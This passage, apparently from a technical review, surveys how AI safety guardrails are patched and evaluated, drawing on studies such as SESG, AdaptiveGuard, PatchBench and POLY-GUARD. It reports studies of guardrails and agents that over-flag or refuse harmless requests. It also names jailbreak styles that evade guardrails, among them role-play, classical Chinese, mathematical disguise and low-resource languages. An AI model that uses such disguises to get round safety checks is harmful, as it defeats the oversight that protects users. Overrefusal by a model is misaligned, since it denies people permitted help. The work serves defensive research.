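A rapid response depends on someone noticing the attack. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, tried to automate this step with a novelty score. They worked with Transurban, a toll road company that was developing a customer service chatbot. Their guardrail turns each message x into an embedding f(x) and computes its distance from the average safe and the average unsafe training message:

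d<sub>c</sub>(x) = √((f(x) − μ<sub>c</sub>)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (f(x) − μ<sub>c</sub>))

Here μ<sub>c</sub> is the mean embedding of class c, and Σ is the covariance, which describes how the training messages vary around their class means. A deviation counts for more in directions where training messages rarely differ. The guardrail treats a message as novel if the smaller of the two distances exceeds a threshold. The best threshold was one that 99% of the training messages stay below.

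In a test with 1,050 disguised attacks and 954 ordinary messages, the detector found 95.5% of the attacks, and 96.8% of its flags were correct, so it also flagged about 3.5% of the ordinary messages. If only one message in a thousand were an attack, fewer than 3% of its flags would be correct, and someone would therefore have to check the flagged messages before the guardrail learned from them.

In the experiment, every flagged message used for training was an attack. The team trained the guardrail on one message at a time, adjusting only a small set of added weights. It reached its best detection rate for an attack style after a median of two updates, and its F1 on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85%. When the team adjusted all the weights instead, that F1 was 80%.

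The guardrail took longer to learn attacks translated into Zulu. When the team stopped the updates for each style early, it caught 92% of the Zulu attacks, 86% of those in one kind of encoding, and 100% of those in the other eight styles. With all the updates, it caught every test attack in all ten styles. But the test had no harmless messages in Zulu, so a guardrail that blocked the whole language would have scored the same.

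### One round at Sangfor

In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of such updates to a commercial guardrail. Some of them work for Sangfor Technologies, the Chinese company that sells the guardrail, so the results are partly the vendor's own. The guardrail is a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters, first trained on about 200,000 Chinese and English records. Since April 2026, Sangfor has updated it mainly through a system called "self-evolving safety guardrails" (SESG).

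SESG deals with two kinds of failure: attacks that disguise a familiar harm in an unfamiliar form, and plainly worded messages about a harm that was missing from the training data. Sangfor's security team collects new attack styles from customers, its own tests, research papers and online forums. The team learns of new kinds of harm mostly from customers, such as a bank that noticed the guardrail was letting through requests for help with gambling.

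The system also searches live traffic with a novelty score. It compares the embedding φ(x) of a conversation with those of its ten nearest neighbours x′ in the training data:

s(x) = (1/10) Σ (1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′)))

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so a high score means the training data contains nothing very similar. SESG also scores each training example against the rest of the training data, and keeps conversations that score higher than 99% of those examples. It then clusters these conversations and passes any cluster with at least 30 members to the security team, which decides whether the cluster is a new harm, a harmless change in traffic or noise.

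This search could easily miss the veiled threats from the worked example. They occur in twenty of every 100,000 messages, so collecting 30 of them takes 150,000 messages even if the score flags every one. It may flag very few, because a veiled threat can closely resemble sincere expressions of worry already in the training data.

Once the security team has confirmed a failure, it writes a description of the problem and supplies at least 30 examples. The rest of the round runs automatically:

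1. Three language models generate about 4,000 examples, half harmful and half harmless.
2. A checking program removes badly formed or wrongly labelled examples and has them replaced.
3. The current guardrail classifies the remaining examples, and SESG selects a training set according to its errors.
4. SESG trains a new guardrail from the original base language model, using all the data retained so far.
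5. A release rule decides whether the new version replaces the old one.

SESG's harmless examples are harder than those in *Rapid Response*. For a new attack style, SESG rewrites harmless requests in the same style, and 20% to 30% of the harmless examples must be near the boundary between harmless and harmful. For a new kind of harm, all of them must be near that boundary. In the round on dangerous safety advice, one harmful example is advice to switch on an extractor fan during a gas leak, which can ignite the gas. A harmless example is advice to open the windows and leave. Both are about the same emergency and have the same confident tone, so the guardrail has to classify them by the advice itself.

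Such pairs are hard to label automatically. Ming and colleagues note that a checking program given a general instruction to look for harm tends to flag both a betting guide and a warning against gambling, or to pass both. They therefore give the program specific rules based on the security team's description of where the boundary lies.

In the third step, the current guardrail classifies each example eight times. An example counts as hard if the guardrail gets it wrong at least once or has an average confidence of 0.8 or less. SESG keeps all the hard examples and adds some easy ones. For the class that the guardrail handles worse, harmful or harmless, it adds one easy example for every four hard ones. For the other class, it adds one for every two. For instance, if 1,500 harmful and 500 harmless examples are hard, SESG adds 375 easy harmful and 250 easy harmless ones. The training set still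 leans towards the guardrail's errors, but less than the hard examples alone would.

Retraining from the base model lets the company discard a bad version without affecting later ones. The old examples also stay in the training data, which helps keep the model from losing earlier abilities, as the HateCheck detectors did.

A new version can be released only if its F1 is at least 95 on the new scenario and has not fallen by more than 5 points on any earlier one. If it scores below 90 on the new scenario, SESG generates new data. For any other failure, SESG adds a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the guardrail answers the same examples repeatedly and is rewarded for correct labels. After a second failure, the scenario goes to the security team.

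A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. Sangfor's earlier manual process took 40 to 90 hours. The rule compares each version only with the one before it, so several small declines could in principle add up to a large one.

### Each round mostly fixed its own scenario

Ming and colleagues describe six rounds in detail. Three dealt with attack styles: requests in classical Chinese, role-play, and requests disguised as mathematics. The other three dealt with false claims about which country a territory belongs to, dangerous safety advice, and help with gambling. The table gives the F1 on each scenario for the original guardrail, the versions just before and just after that scenario's round, and the final version.

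| Round and scenario | Original | Just before | Just after | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Classical Chinese | 72.68 | 72.68 | 96.65 | 96.24 |
| 2. Territorial misinformation | 21.56 | 24.62 | 98.98 | 99.12 |
| 3. Dangerous safety advice | 60.96 | 70.00 | 99.21 | 99.22 |
| 4. Gambling | 52.42 | 59.97 | 98.61 | 98.20 |
| 5. Role-play | 84.13 | 87.33 | 98.44 | 97.87 |
| 6. Mathematical disguise | 57.95 | 68.67 | 97.00 | 97.00 |

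The two middle columns show that a patch for one scenario helped little with others. The score for territorial misinformation rose by only three points in the round on classical Chinese, then by 74 points in its own round. The round on territorial misinformation did not improve results for dangerous safety advice, where F1 fell from 71.29 to 70.00, although both scenarios involve false statements. The score for the mathematical disguise rose by about 11 points over the first five rounds and by 28 in the sixth.

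The column for the version just before also serves as a control. The test sets contain harmful messages that the deployed guardrail had missed and harmless ones it had wrongly flagged, so a retrained guardrail might do better on them simply because it makes different mistakes. But every version was retrained from the base model, and the improvement was small without examples of the scenario. The large gains must therefore come mostly from the new examples.

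A larger model did not avoid the failures either. A model with eight billion parameters, trained on the original data, scored only 20.32 on territorial misinformation. After the same six rounds, it scored 99.46.

High scores just after a round are partly due to the release rule. The published scores suggest that the team applied the rule to these same test sets, in which case no version scoring below 95 on its own scenario could be released. Some sets are also small. The one for dangerous safety advice has 184 cases, and an F1 of 99.21 on it corresponds to two mistakes.

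Stronger evidence comes from three test sets that the team built from other researchers' published attacks, one for each attack style. They contain only harmful messages, so precision is always 100% and recall can be calculated from the F1 score. During the round on each style, recall rose from 60% to 89% for classical Chinese, from 80% to 96% for role-play, and from 63% to 86% for mathematical disguises. The guardrail had therefore learned more than patterns specific to Sangfor's data generator, although it still missed about one in seven mathematical attacks.

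The harmless examples also seem to have worked. The original guardrail flagged 67% of the harmless role-play messages in the test set, which suggests that it treated role-play itself as a warning sign. After training on the role-play examples, it flagged fewer than 2%. For gambling, the false positive rate fell from 17.8% to 1.5%.

The team also tracked F1 on six public benchmarks of general harm detection, one of them released by Markov and colleagues at OpenAI:

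| Benchmark | Original | Lowest of versions 1–5 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 86.29 | 86.26 | 88.46 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.52 | 85.82 | 86.60 |
| XSTest | 79.74 | 80.86 | 82.68 |
| OpenAI moderation set | 77.00 | 73.76 | 76.76 |
| CHiSafetyBench | 88.54 | 88.54 | 91.55 |
| S-Eval | 93.72 | 91.11 | 94.70 |

Performance on general benchmarks held up well. The largest single-round drop was four points on OpenAI's test set, in the gambling round, and most of it was recovered in the next round. The release rule would not have caught this drop because it covers only the new scenarios. These benchmarks contain far more harmful text than live traffic does, so they don't reliably show how often the guardrail interrupts ordinary customers.

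Ming and colleagues also ran AdaptiveGuard on the six scenarios. Its novelty detector did not flag territorial misinformation or dangerous safety advice because the messages looked ordinary, and its F1 on those two scenarios stayed at 18.80 and 70.05. On the other four, the team gave it all of SESG's generated examples, and its F1 reached 86 to 94. A novelty score based on unusual form can miss harmful messages written in plain language.

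### Hard examples alone were not enough

The team tested how SESG selects its training data by repeating two rounds with different selections. The number of new training examples is in brackets.

| New training examples | Gambling, F1 | Role-play, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original guardrail) | 52.42 | 84.12 |
| All generated examples | 97.32 (4,000) | 98.46 (4,000) |
| Hard examples only | 90.06 (2,080) | 89.37 (1,674) |
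| Hard and easy, SESG's proportions | 98.61 (2,740) | 98.44 (2,235) |
| Hard and easy, proportions reversed | 94.00 (2,980) | 97.26 (2,368) |

Training on the hard examples alone gave an F1 score 8.6 points lower on gambling and 9.1 points lower on role-play than training on SESG's selection. The role-play gap may be overstated, because the recall and false positive rate published for that version imply an F1 of about 93.6, which would make the gap about 5 points. In either case, patching a guardrail with only its mistakes can leave it worse than patching it with those mistakes and similar cases it already gets right.

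One reason is that most of the hard examples were harmful, because the original guardrail missed more than half of the harmful gambling messages. A guardrail trained only on the hard examples flagged 8.8% of the harmless gambling messages, compared with 1.5% for one trained on SESG's selection.

The evidence that careful selection works better than using every example is much weaker. The two were equal on role-play, and the 1.3-point difference on gambling comes from about nine messages out of 756. The main benefit of selection is a smaller training set, which matters because every later round trains on the same examples again.

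### The scenario that failed twice

From April to June 2026, Sangfor had 15 new scenarios to add to its guardrail, including the six above. SESG closed 14 of them, meaning the new versions satisfied the company's own release rule. The exception was an attack in a low-resource language, one with little text available for training language models. After SESG failed twice to close it, the scenario went to the security team.

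Ming and colleagues blame the generated examples, because the language models that write them are weak in such languages. If so, the usual remedy of generating more examples would not have helped much. A checking program built on similar models might miss the errors too.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) are more hopeful in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, which studies whether language models themselves refuse harmful requests, without a separate guardrail. Three models with seven to nine billion parameters refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, such as English and Chinese, but only 43.9% in six low-resource ones, such as Swahili and Khmer. The models might fail to detect the harm in these languages, or detect it and answer anyway.

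The researchers averaged a model's internal activity over harmful requests and over harmless ones, using only high-resource languages. They took the difference between the two averages as a direction v, and scored the harmfulness of each new request by projecting its activity onto v. The score's AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance in all the low-resource ones. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower overall than those in high-resource ones.

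Suppose harmful requests in English score between 0.6 and 1.0 and harmless ones between 0 and 0.4, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them. If harmful requests in Khmer score between 0.3 and 0.7 and harmless ones below 0.2, the same threshold misses many of the harmful ones, while a threshold of 0.25 catches them all. Last-layer retraining can correct this kind of misplaced boundary, and here changing the threshold for Khmer is enough.

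One or two harmful and harmless examples in the target language were often enough to find a better threshold. The researchers then built a slightly more complex classifier from ten such directions and used it to control the model. If it classified a request as harmful, they added the harmfulness direction to the model's activity, which makes refusal more likely; otherwise, they removed that direction. The table shows the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of harmless ones refused, in percentage points, averaged over the six low-resource languages.

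| Model | Unchanged | High-resource examples only | With 32 harmful and 32 harmless local examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

Qwen and Gemma achieved most of their gain without examples in the target language. Llama clearly improved when given these examples but got worse without them. Across the three models, combining the intervention with target-language examples raised the refusal rate from 43.9% to 67.2% for harmful requests and from 9.9% to 12.7% for harmless ones.

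About a third of the harmful requests still got an answer. In Gemma, the classifier had labelled nearly all of these harmless. In Qwen, it had labelled two thirds of them harmful, but the model answered anyway. A separate guardrail would avoid this second problem because it can block a request regardless of how the model responds. The published figures imply that the classifier correctly labelled 84.5% of the harmful requests in Qwen, 90.6% in Gemma and 67.9% in Llama.

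This may not have solved Sangfor's problem. The harmful requests came from collections of dangerous instructions and the harmless ones from a collection of everyday tasks, so they differ in subject as well as harmfulness, which makes them much easier to separate than a betting guide and a warning against gambling. Both sets were mostly machine-translated from English, which may preserve familiar ways of expressing harm. Sangfor's guardrail is also much smaller than the models in the study, and its internal activity may separate harmful from harmless requests less well.

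Still, Aziz and colleagues suggest a sensible order of work. A developer could first have native speakers write a few dozen harmful requests and about as many borderline benign ones. If the guardrail scores most of the harmful requests above the benign ones, a separate threshold for the language may be enough. If the scores overlap, the guardrail needs better training data or a different base model.

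Another approach is to transfer knowledge from high-resource languages during training. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment*, trained a guardrail on 1,000 English examples and their machine translations into five languages. It learned to write out its reasoning, and a final stage used its correct answers in one language to correct its mistakes in another. The guardrail was competitive despite the small training set, but on a public set of chatbot conversations its macro F1 was 84.3 in English and only 73.6 in Bengali and 73.8 in Hindi. The final stage had raised the Bengali and Hindi scores by less than a point each.

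*CREST* (2025) instead sorts 100 languages into groups of similar ones and trains on 13 high-resource languages chosen to represent every group. Another option is to leave the guardrail alone and translate every message before classifying it. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites work in which translating first did better than multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages. However, translation adds a delay, and a poor translation may lose the hint in a veiled threat.

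### A separate classifier for each threat

Each of Sangfor's rounds mostly fixed only its own scenario, so a developer might prefer to give every new threat its own classifier. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* tests a system of this kind, called RouteGuard. A router selects which of five small expert classifiers should check a conversation. The experts cover the actions of AI agents, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks such as hate speech. If the router classifies the conversation as safe, no expert checks it.

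To add a threat to RouteGuard, the developer trains a new expert and leaves the others unchanged, so the patch can't damage them. Only the router needs an update, and the researchers updated it with 20% of the data from all the domains. Single guardrails fine-tuned on one new domain after another became worse at naming the category of harm, while RouteGuard largely kept this ability.

The comparison favours RouteGuard because the single guardrails did not train on the older data again. Sangfor's guardrail, which did, kept its earlier abilities. Each round of its training took about six hours on eight graphics cards, so for a model of this size, the time needed for full retraining is not a strong reason to use separate classifiers.

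The experts themselves often outperformed a single guardrail of the same size. The table gives macro F1 over the categories in each domain for models with 0.6 billion parameters.

| Domain | Expert | Single guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Actions of AI agents | 94.37 | 80.64 |
| Cybersecurity | 83.68 | 80.62 |
| Physical harm | 78.63 | 73.12 |
| Social risks | 70.66 | 68.94 |
| Non-violent misconduct | 81.53 | 82.58 |

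The advantage was largest for AI agents, where the rules differ most from those for ordinary conversation. An agent that deletes emails without permission breaks a rule even if nothing in the text is offensive. Much of the advantage disappeared in the complete system. With its largest router, RouteGuard's macro F1 over all 15 categories was 70.99, compared with 70.54 for the best single guardrail. On data from sources left out of training, RouteGuard's best macro F1 was 31.01, compared with 28.93 for the best single guardrail in that test.

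The router is a likely reason for the small overall gain, because an expert can't help with messages that the router doesn't send to it. A new expert for veiled threats would have the same limit, as does the reasoning model behind OpenAI's fast classifier, so the developer would also have to train the router on veiled threats and on harmless messages that resemble them.

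## Side effects on harmless text near a patched failure

A patch that catches every new veiled threat can still be a poor repair if it also flags messages from parents worried about their child's walk to school. Canesse and colleagues built PatchBench to measure this kind of damage. They patched the internal activity of language models that answer users' requests and did not test safety classifiers, so only their method of measurement carries over directly to them.

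### The neighbourhood test

The team gave eight open models 15,314 English prompts from public jailbreak collections. WildGuard, an open guardrail, identified 6,380 cases in which a model had given a harmful answer. A language model compared these in pairs to rank them by severity, and the researchers chose each model's 50 clearest failures by hand, for a total of 400.

For each failure, another language model wrote 29 neighbours:

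- 19 harmful variants: ten paraphrases, translations into French and Spanish, and seven versions with altered punctuation, capitals, spelling or grammar
- five harmless prompts with the same structure
- five harmless prompts that reuse the key words

The first score, harmful-neighbour correction, is the share of the original prompt and its 19 variants that the patched model refuses. The second, benign-neighbour preservation, is the share of the ten harmless prompts that the model does not refuse. A model that refused everything would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

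WildGuard also identified the refusals. Its labels matched the majority vote of three human annotators on 92.6% of 202 sampled responses. It missed 11 refusals and wrongly labeled four other responses as refusals, so the true damage to harmless prompts may be slightly larger than measured.

The team tested four patches, all of which push a model's internal activity towards refusal. The simplest, AST, adds αr to the activity in the middle layers for every prompt, where r is a direction associated with refusal and α is a fixed strength. CAST does this only when the activity resembles what harmful prompts produce. AdaSteer and AlphaSteer adjust the push for each prompt. The table shows results for two of the models and their accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

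| Model and patch | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4B, unpatched | 18.2% | 98.8% | 58.4% |
| AST | 87.1% | 28.4% | 41.2% |
| CAST | 58.5% | 76.8% | 57.9% |
| AdaSteer | 87.6% | 86.7% | 54.4% |
| AlphaSteer | 65.8% | 94.8% | 48.2% |
| Llama 8B, unpatched | 31.2% | 97.1% | 68.3% |
| AST | 88.4% | 47.8% | 62.1% |
| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | 68.2% |
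| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | 62.5% |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | 65.8% |

On Gemma, AST and AdaSteer did similarly well on harmful prompts, but the model answered only 28.4% of the harmless neighbours with AST, compared with 86.7% with AdaSteer. A developer who tested only harmful prompts would miss this difference. AdaSteer's result shows that the failures on Gemma could be fixed without as much damage as AST caused. On Llama, however, every patch lowered the share of harmless neighbours answered by at least 23 percentage points.

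The general knowledge test, MMLU, did not reliably show this damage. CAST lowered Llama's MMLU score by only 0.07 points but its score on harmless neighbours by 26.3. On a third model, Mistral 7B, AdaSteer lowered the MMLU score by almost 12 points and the score on harmless neighbours by only about three, so both tests are needed.

On Llama, AlphaSteer did little damage to harmless prompts that reused key words from the failing prompts, but much more to harmless prompts with the same structure. Testing only the prompts that reused key words would have missed most of the damage.

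The ranking of the patches depends on the model. On Llama-4-Scout (109 billion parameters), AST had some of the mildest side effects, with the model answering 94.5% of harmless neighbours, but it corrected fewer failures than AlphaSteer. When GPT-4o wrote the neighbours instead, the average results barely changed, although CAST's score for harmless prompts on Gemma fell from 76.8% to 66.4%. Small differences between two patches may therefore come from the choice of test prompts.

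### Minimally edited pairs in sexism and hate speech detection

Training can damage classifiers in a similar way, even when the data are meant to prevent such damage. Counterfactually augmented data consist of text pairs, like those in the emoji patch, in which a small edit flips the correct label. For example, replacing "women" with "beginners" may make a sexist remark about drivers harmless.

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, tested this on detectors of sexism and hate speech. Edited texts made up a quarter of the sexism training data and about half of the hate speech training data. The test posts came from other sources and all contained gendered words or other identity terms. The team also tested the detectors on HateCheck. The table shows the results for BERT.

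| Test | Training data | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, real posts | Original only | 16% | 64% |
| Sexism, real posts | With edited texts | 37% | 33% |
| Hate speech, real posts | Original only | 36% | 44% |
| Hate speech, real posts | With edited texts | 43% | 24% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | Original only | 24% | 35% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | With edited texts | 8% | 13% |

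On real posts, the detectors missed far fewer harmful texts but flagged more harmless ones. A developer who checked only F1, averaged over both classes, would have seen an improvement. But about half of the posts in the sexism test were sexist. If instead only 100 of 10,000 posts with gendered words were sexist, the new detector would catch about 31 more sexist posts and wrongly flag about 2,080 more harmless ones. The comparison also did not hold the false positive rate fixed, so part of the change may be equivalent to lowering the detectors' threshold.

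The sexism result is surprising because all the edited texts in that training set were harmless. Sen and colleagues suspect that edits to identity words caused it. Such edits can leave a word like "women" only in the sexist version of a pair. The paired templates for OpenAI's 2022 classifier had the same weakness.

On HateCheck, the hate speech detector's error rates both fell. Over half of the edits in its training data changed words that express emotion, so it probably learned that a sentence like "I absolutely adore Muslims" is harmless. Of the models trained on different types of edit, those trained only on edits to identity words and similar core features had the highest false positive rates on HateCheck. For hate speech, mixing these with other edits reduced false positives without lowering F1. The same detector still flagged more harmless posts in real data, so fewer false positives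 on HateCheck's simple sentences did not guarantee fewer on real posts.

Newer systems still react to identity words. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that commercial moderation services flagged too much harmless speech about Black, LGBTQIA+, Muslim and Jewish people, while missing much of the hate against disabled, Asian and Latinx people. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) found that guardrails and training-data filters over-flagged mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans. People would not have removed 91.3% of the content the guardrails flagged. A low base rate of harm could explain part of that figure, but not the differences between groups.

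### What minimal edits leave out

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why classifiers trained on pairs of original and edited texts with opposite labels may fail to generalise. Everything an edit leaves unchanged appears once with each label, so it doesn't help the classifier predict the label. This is the intended effect for misleading words, but it also applies to any meaningful feature that nobody edited.

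One example comes from models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Suppose a picture shows two children eating pizza. An annotator changes "The two children are eating" to "The two children are drinking", which makes the sentence false. A model trained on such pairs learns to compare the verbs. The number "two" appears in both the true and the false version, so the model may learn to ignore it and accept "The three children are eating".

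Joshi and He worked this out for a linear model in which the meaningful features have an average signal μ of length 1. If the edits change only a part of these features, with signal μ<sub>1</sub>, and the misleading features are equally strong, then training on the pairs is worse than using no pairs at all whenever

‖μ<sub>1</sub>‖² < (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.77.

In this simplified setting, then, the edits must cover more than about three quarters of the squared signal to be worth making.

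The same pattern appeared in RoBERTa. Each version in the table was trained on 1,400 examples, either ordinary ones or 700 pairs whose members differ by a single type of edit.

| Training data | Test: replaced words | Test: inserted words | Test: negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Pairs with replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Pairs with inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |

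Training on either kind of pair improved accuracy on its own type of edit and reduced it on the others. The smaller losses are within the variation between training runs, but the 14-point drop on negation is larger. Including more types of edit, with the total number of examples held fixed, improved accuracy on a different dataset. An earlier study, *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020), found that models trained on edited pairs generalised no better than models trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

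The edits can also strengthen an existing shortcut. Annotators often made a sentence false by adding "not", and the ordinary data already linked negation with contradiction. After training on the pairs, accuracy on a test designed to expose this shortcut fell from 57.5% to 49.6%. If a developer made threats harmless mainly by inserting "not", a classifier could learn to pass threats that contain the word, such as "I'm not saying anything will happen to her, but...".

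### When one fix makes another flaw worse

A classifier may rely on several shortcuts at once, and a patch for one can increase the errors caused by another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) studied this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, using composite images of city and country cars. The background and an object beside the car, such as a cow or a fire hydrant, each matched the type of car in 95% of the training images. The table shows how many points of accuracy the classifier lost on images with a mismatched background, a mismatched object or both, compared with its average on the usual mix of images.

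| Training | Background | Object | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 14.6 | 11.3 | 68.5 |
| Group DRO with background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO with both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Group DRO with background labels largely fixed the background failure but more than doubled the loss from a mismatched object. With labels for both shortcuts, it reduced both losses, but this requires knowing about both shortcuts.

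Just Train Twice needs no such labels for training, but it had the same problem. When the first model trained for one pass through the data, the loss from mismatched backgrounds shrank and the loss from mismatched objects grew. Two passes had the opposite effect. The first model relied mostly on the background after one pass and about equally on both cues after two, so its mistakes reflected different flaws.

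Alavi (2026) proposes in *Peel, Don't Whack* that a shortcut sometimes produces the right answer by accident, so removing it can cause new errors. Suppose a classifier adds up three pieces of evidence and flags a message if the total is positive. A threatening meaning adds 2. A violent word adds 1.5, and its absence subtracts 1.5. Blunt language adds 2.5, and polite language subtracts 2.5. A polite threat with a violent word then scores 2 + 1.5 − 2.5 = 1, and the classifier flags it. If a patch stops the classifier from using violent words as evidence, the same threat scores 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and the classifier misses it.

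A polite threat without a violent word, the worst case before the patch at −2, also rises to −0.5. Alavi proves for a simplified linear model that removing a shortcut never lowers accuracy on the worst group but can lower it on other groups, so worst-group accuracy can hide this kind of damage.

Alavi confirmed the pattern on bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Removing the dependence on the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on photographs in which only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Removing both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

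Li and colleagues reduced both losses in the car images to under three points by training a separate last layer for each kind of altered image and combining the layers' predictions. Their method doesn't need each image labelled, but the developer must still know which shortcuts to alter. For veiled threats, the developer would have to suspect that the classifier relies on politeness before anyone had reported a polite threat.

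### Whether harmless neighbours in training prevent the damage

These patches may have lacked the right harmless examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* is the most thorough attempt to supply them. Its source data contain 155,769 harmless counterparts of harmful prompts, and a separate set of everyday prompts guards against false flags on text far from any harmful topic. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the false positive rate was 4.3% for the smaller version of the guardrail and 3.5% for the larger one.

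In an early design without such examples, the developers translated only the harmful prompts into other languages, and the guardrail then flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. They corrected the imbalance by translating both the harmful and harmless prompts in each pair. Sangfor also saw far fewer false positives when it used near-boundary benign examples.

Adding harmless neighbours to the training data often helps, but it is not enough. The sexism detector trained on hundreds of harmless near-copies of sexist posts and still flagged more than twice as many harmless posts. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports a similar result in AI agents trained to resist malicious instructions. To reduce false positives, the training included harmless security documents labelled as safe. The agents then accepted instructions to "override timeout settings" but refused guidance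 on bypassing certificate checks in a test environment. They had learned to react to a trigger word combined with a security topic, so the shortcut was narrower but still there.

PatchBench gives mixed evidence. Canesse and colleagues chose the strength of each patch using separate validation prompts that included harmless neighbours, yet Llama's performance still fell sharply. But they used these neighbours only to choose settings, not to train the patches. CAST, for instance, learned to recognise harmful prompts by contrasting them with everyday tasks, which are much easier to distinguish from harmful prompts than harmless neighbours are. Training on harmless neighbours might have worked better.

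Wrong labels can also undo the benefit. In Alavi's bird experiment, worst-group accuracy after removing the background shortcut fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the edits swapped in a bird of the other class but kept the old label. Similar mistakes are easy to make with harmful text. *GLiGuard* attributes a notable portion of its apparent false positives to debatable benchmark labels.

### A neighbourhood test for a classifier

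Adapting the test to a classifier mostly means replacing "refused" with "flagged". All numbers in the following example are invented. A developer has collected 60 veiled threats that the classifier missed, and uses 20 for the patch and 40 for the test. For each of the 40, writers produce ten harmful variants, five harmless messages with the same structure and five with the same key words. For the threat about the daughter on her way to school, these might include:

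- Harmful variant: "Your son cycles home alone, doesn't he? I'd hate for him to have an accident."
- Same structure: "It would be a shame if something spoiled your daughter's party on Saturday."
- Same key words: "Something happened to your daughter's bag on her way to school. The driver has it."

Several people should label the messages without knowing which ones are meant to be harmless. A threat and everything derived from it must all go in either the patch or the test. *HaloGuard 1.0* splits its own data this way.

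Some of the harmless messages should each reuse several key words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guardrails on harmless prompts with words typical of attempts to hijack a language model. One guardrail, Granite, wrongly flagged 1.77% of prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three.

The developer compares two patches. Patch A contains only veiled threats, while patch B also contains harmless messages that resemble those threats. For each version of the classifier, the developer sets the threshold so that 1% of ordinary harmless messages are flagged.

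| Invented results | Before | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful variants flagged, of 400 | 80 (20%) | 340 (85%) | 300 (75%) |
| Harmless, same structure, passed, of 200 | 196 (98%) | 96 (48%) | 180 (90%) |
| Harmless, same key words, passed, of 200 | 190 (95%) | 150 (75%) | 182 (91%) |
| Harmful flagged minus harmless flagged | 16.5 points | 46.5 points | 65.5 points |

Patch A catches more threats, but patch B better separates threats from harmless messages. The last row uses a measure from *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study that shows why a block rate on harmful prompts is not enough. One guardrail in that study blocked 99% of harmful prompts, but its block rate on deliberately difficult harmless prompts was at most 23 points lower, so it must have blocked at least 76% of those too.

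The developer can also estimate each patch's effect on real traffic. Suppose 100,000 messages include 20 veiled threats and 200 harmless messages like those in the test. Patch A would catch 13 more threats and wrongly flag 70 more of the 200 harmless messages. Patch B would catch 11 more threats and wrongly flag 12 more of the harmless messages.

Most classifiers produce scores, so the developer can also measure how often a threat scores higher than its harmless neighbours. If a patch raises every score in the neighbourhood by the same amount, the classifier catches more threats, but this rate stays the same.

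The 200 harmless messages of each kind come from only 40 threats, and messages based on the same threat will often get the same verdict. If they always did, the margin of error on patch B's 90% would be about nine points either way, compared with four for 200 unrelated messages. So adding more threats would improve the test more than writing more harmless messages for each threat.

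## Auditing a guardrail for rare hazards

The neighbourhood test starts from failures that a developer already knows about. An audit looks for unknown failures, usually starting from a list of hazards that the guardrail should catch. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compiled a very long list of this kind from more than 150 published policies. These include the rules of platforms such as Instagram and YouTube, employers' codes of conduct, ethics guidance for lawyers, and laws such as the EU's AI Act.

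A language model split the policies into rules that each prohibit one thing, merged duplicates, and sorted the remaining rules, over 1,000 in total, into more than 400 categories. Language models with little or no safety training then wrote messages that break each rule. In several domains, a model also rewrote these messages, changing only enough to give them a legitimate purpose. The benchmark has more than 100,000 cases, about half of them harmless.

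### Scores that vary by category

Kang and colleagues tested 19 guardrails with their default settings. The standard deviation of F1 across categories was generally above 10 points. The table averages the published scores of all 19 guardrails on five platforms' rules and compares the category that includes hate speech with the weakest category.

| Platform | Hate speech, F1 | Weakest category | Its F1 |
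|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 64 | Identity misrepresentation | 24 |
| YouTube | 72 | Impersonation | 28 |
| Spotify | 58 | Impersonation | 27 |
| Discord | 61 | Gambling | 34 |
| Reddit | 65 | Age and eligibility | 15 |

The paper's text gives somewhat higher averages for Instagram, 71.5 and 27.3, but the gap is similar. Some of the 19 guardrails do badly on almost everything, which lowers the averages, but strong ones have the same gap. The best guardrail on Instagram's rules overall, which uses GPT-4o, scored 89.4 on hate speech and 47.3 on identity misrepresentation. All 19 scored 59.6 or lower on identity misrepresentation, which is worse than flagging every message, since that gives an F1 of 66.7 on a test where half the messages are harmful.

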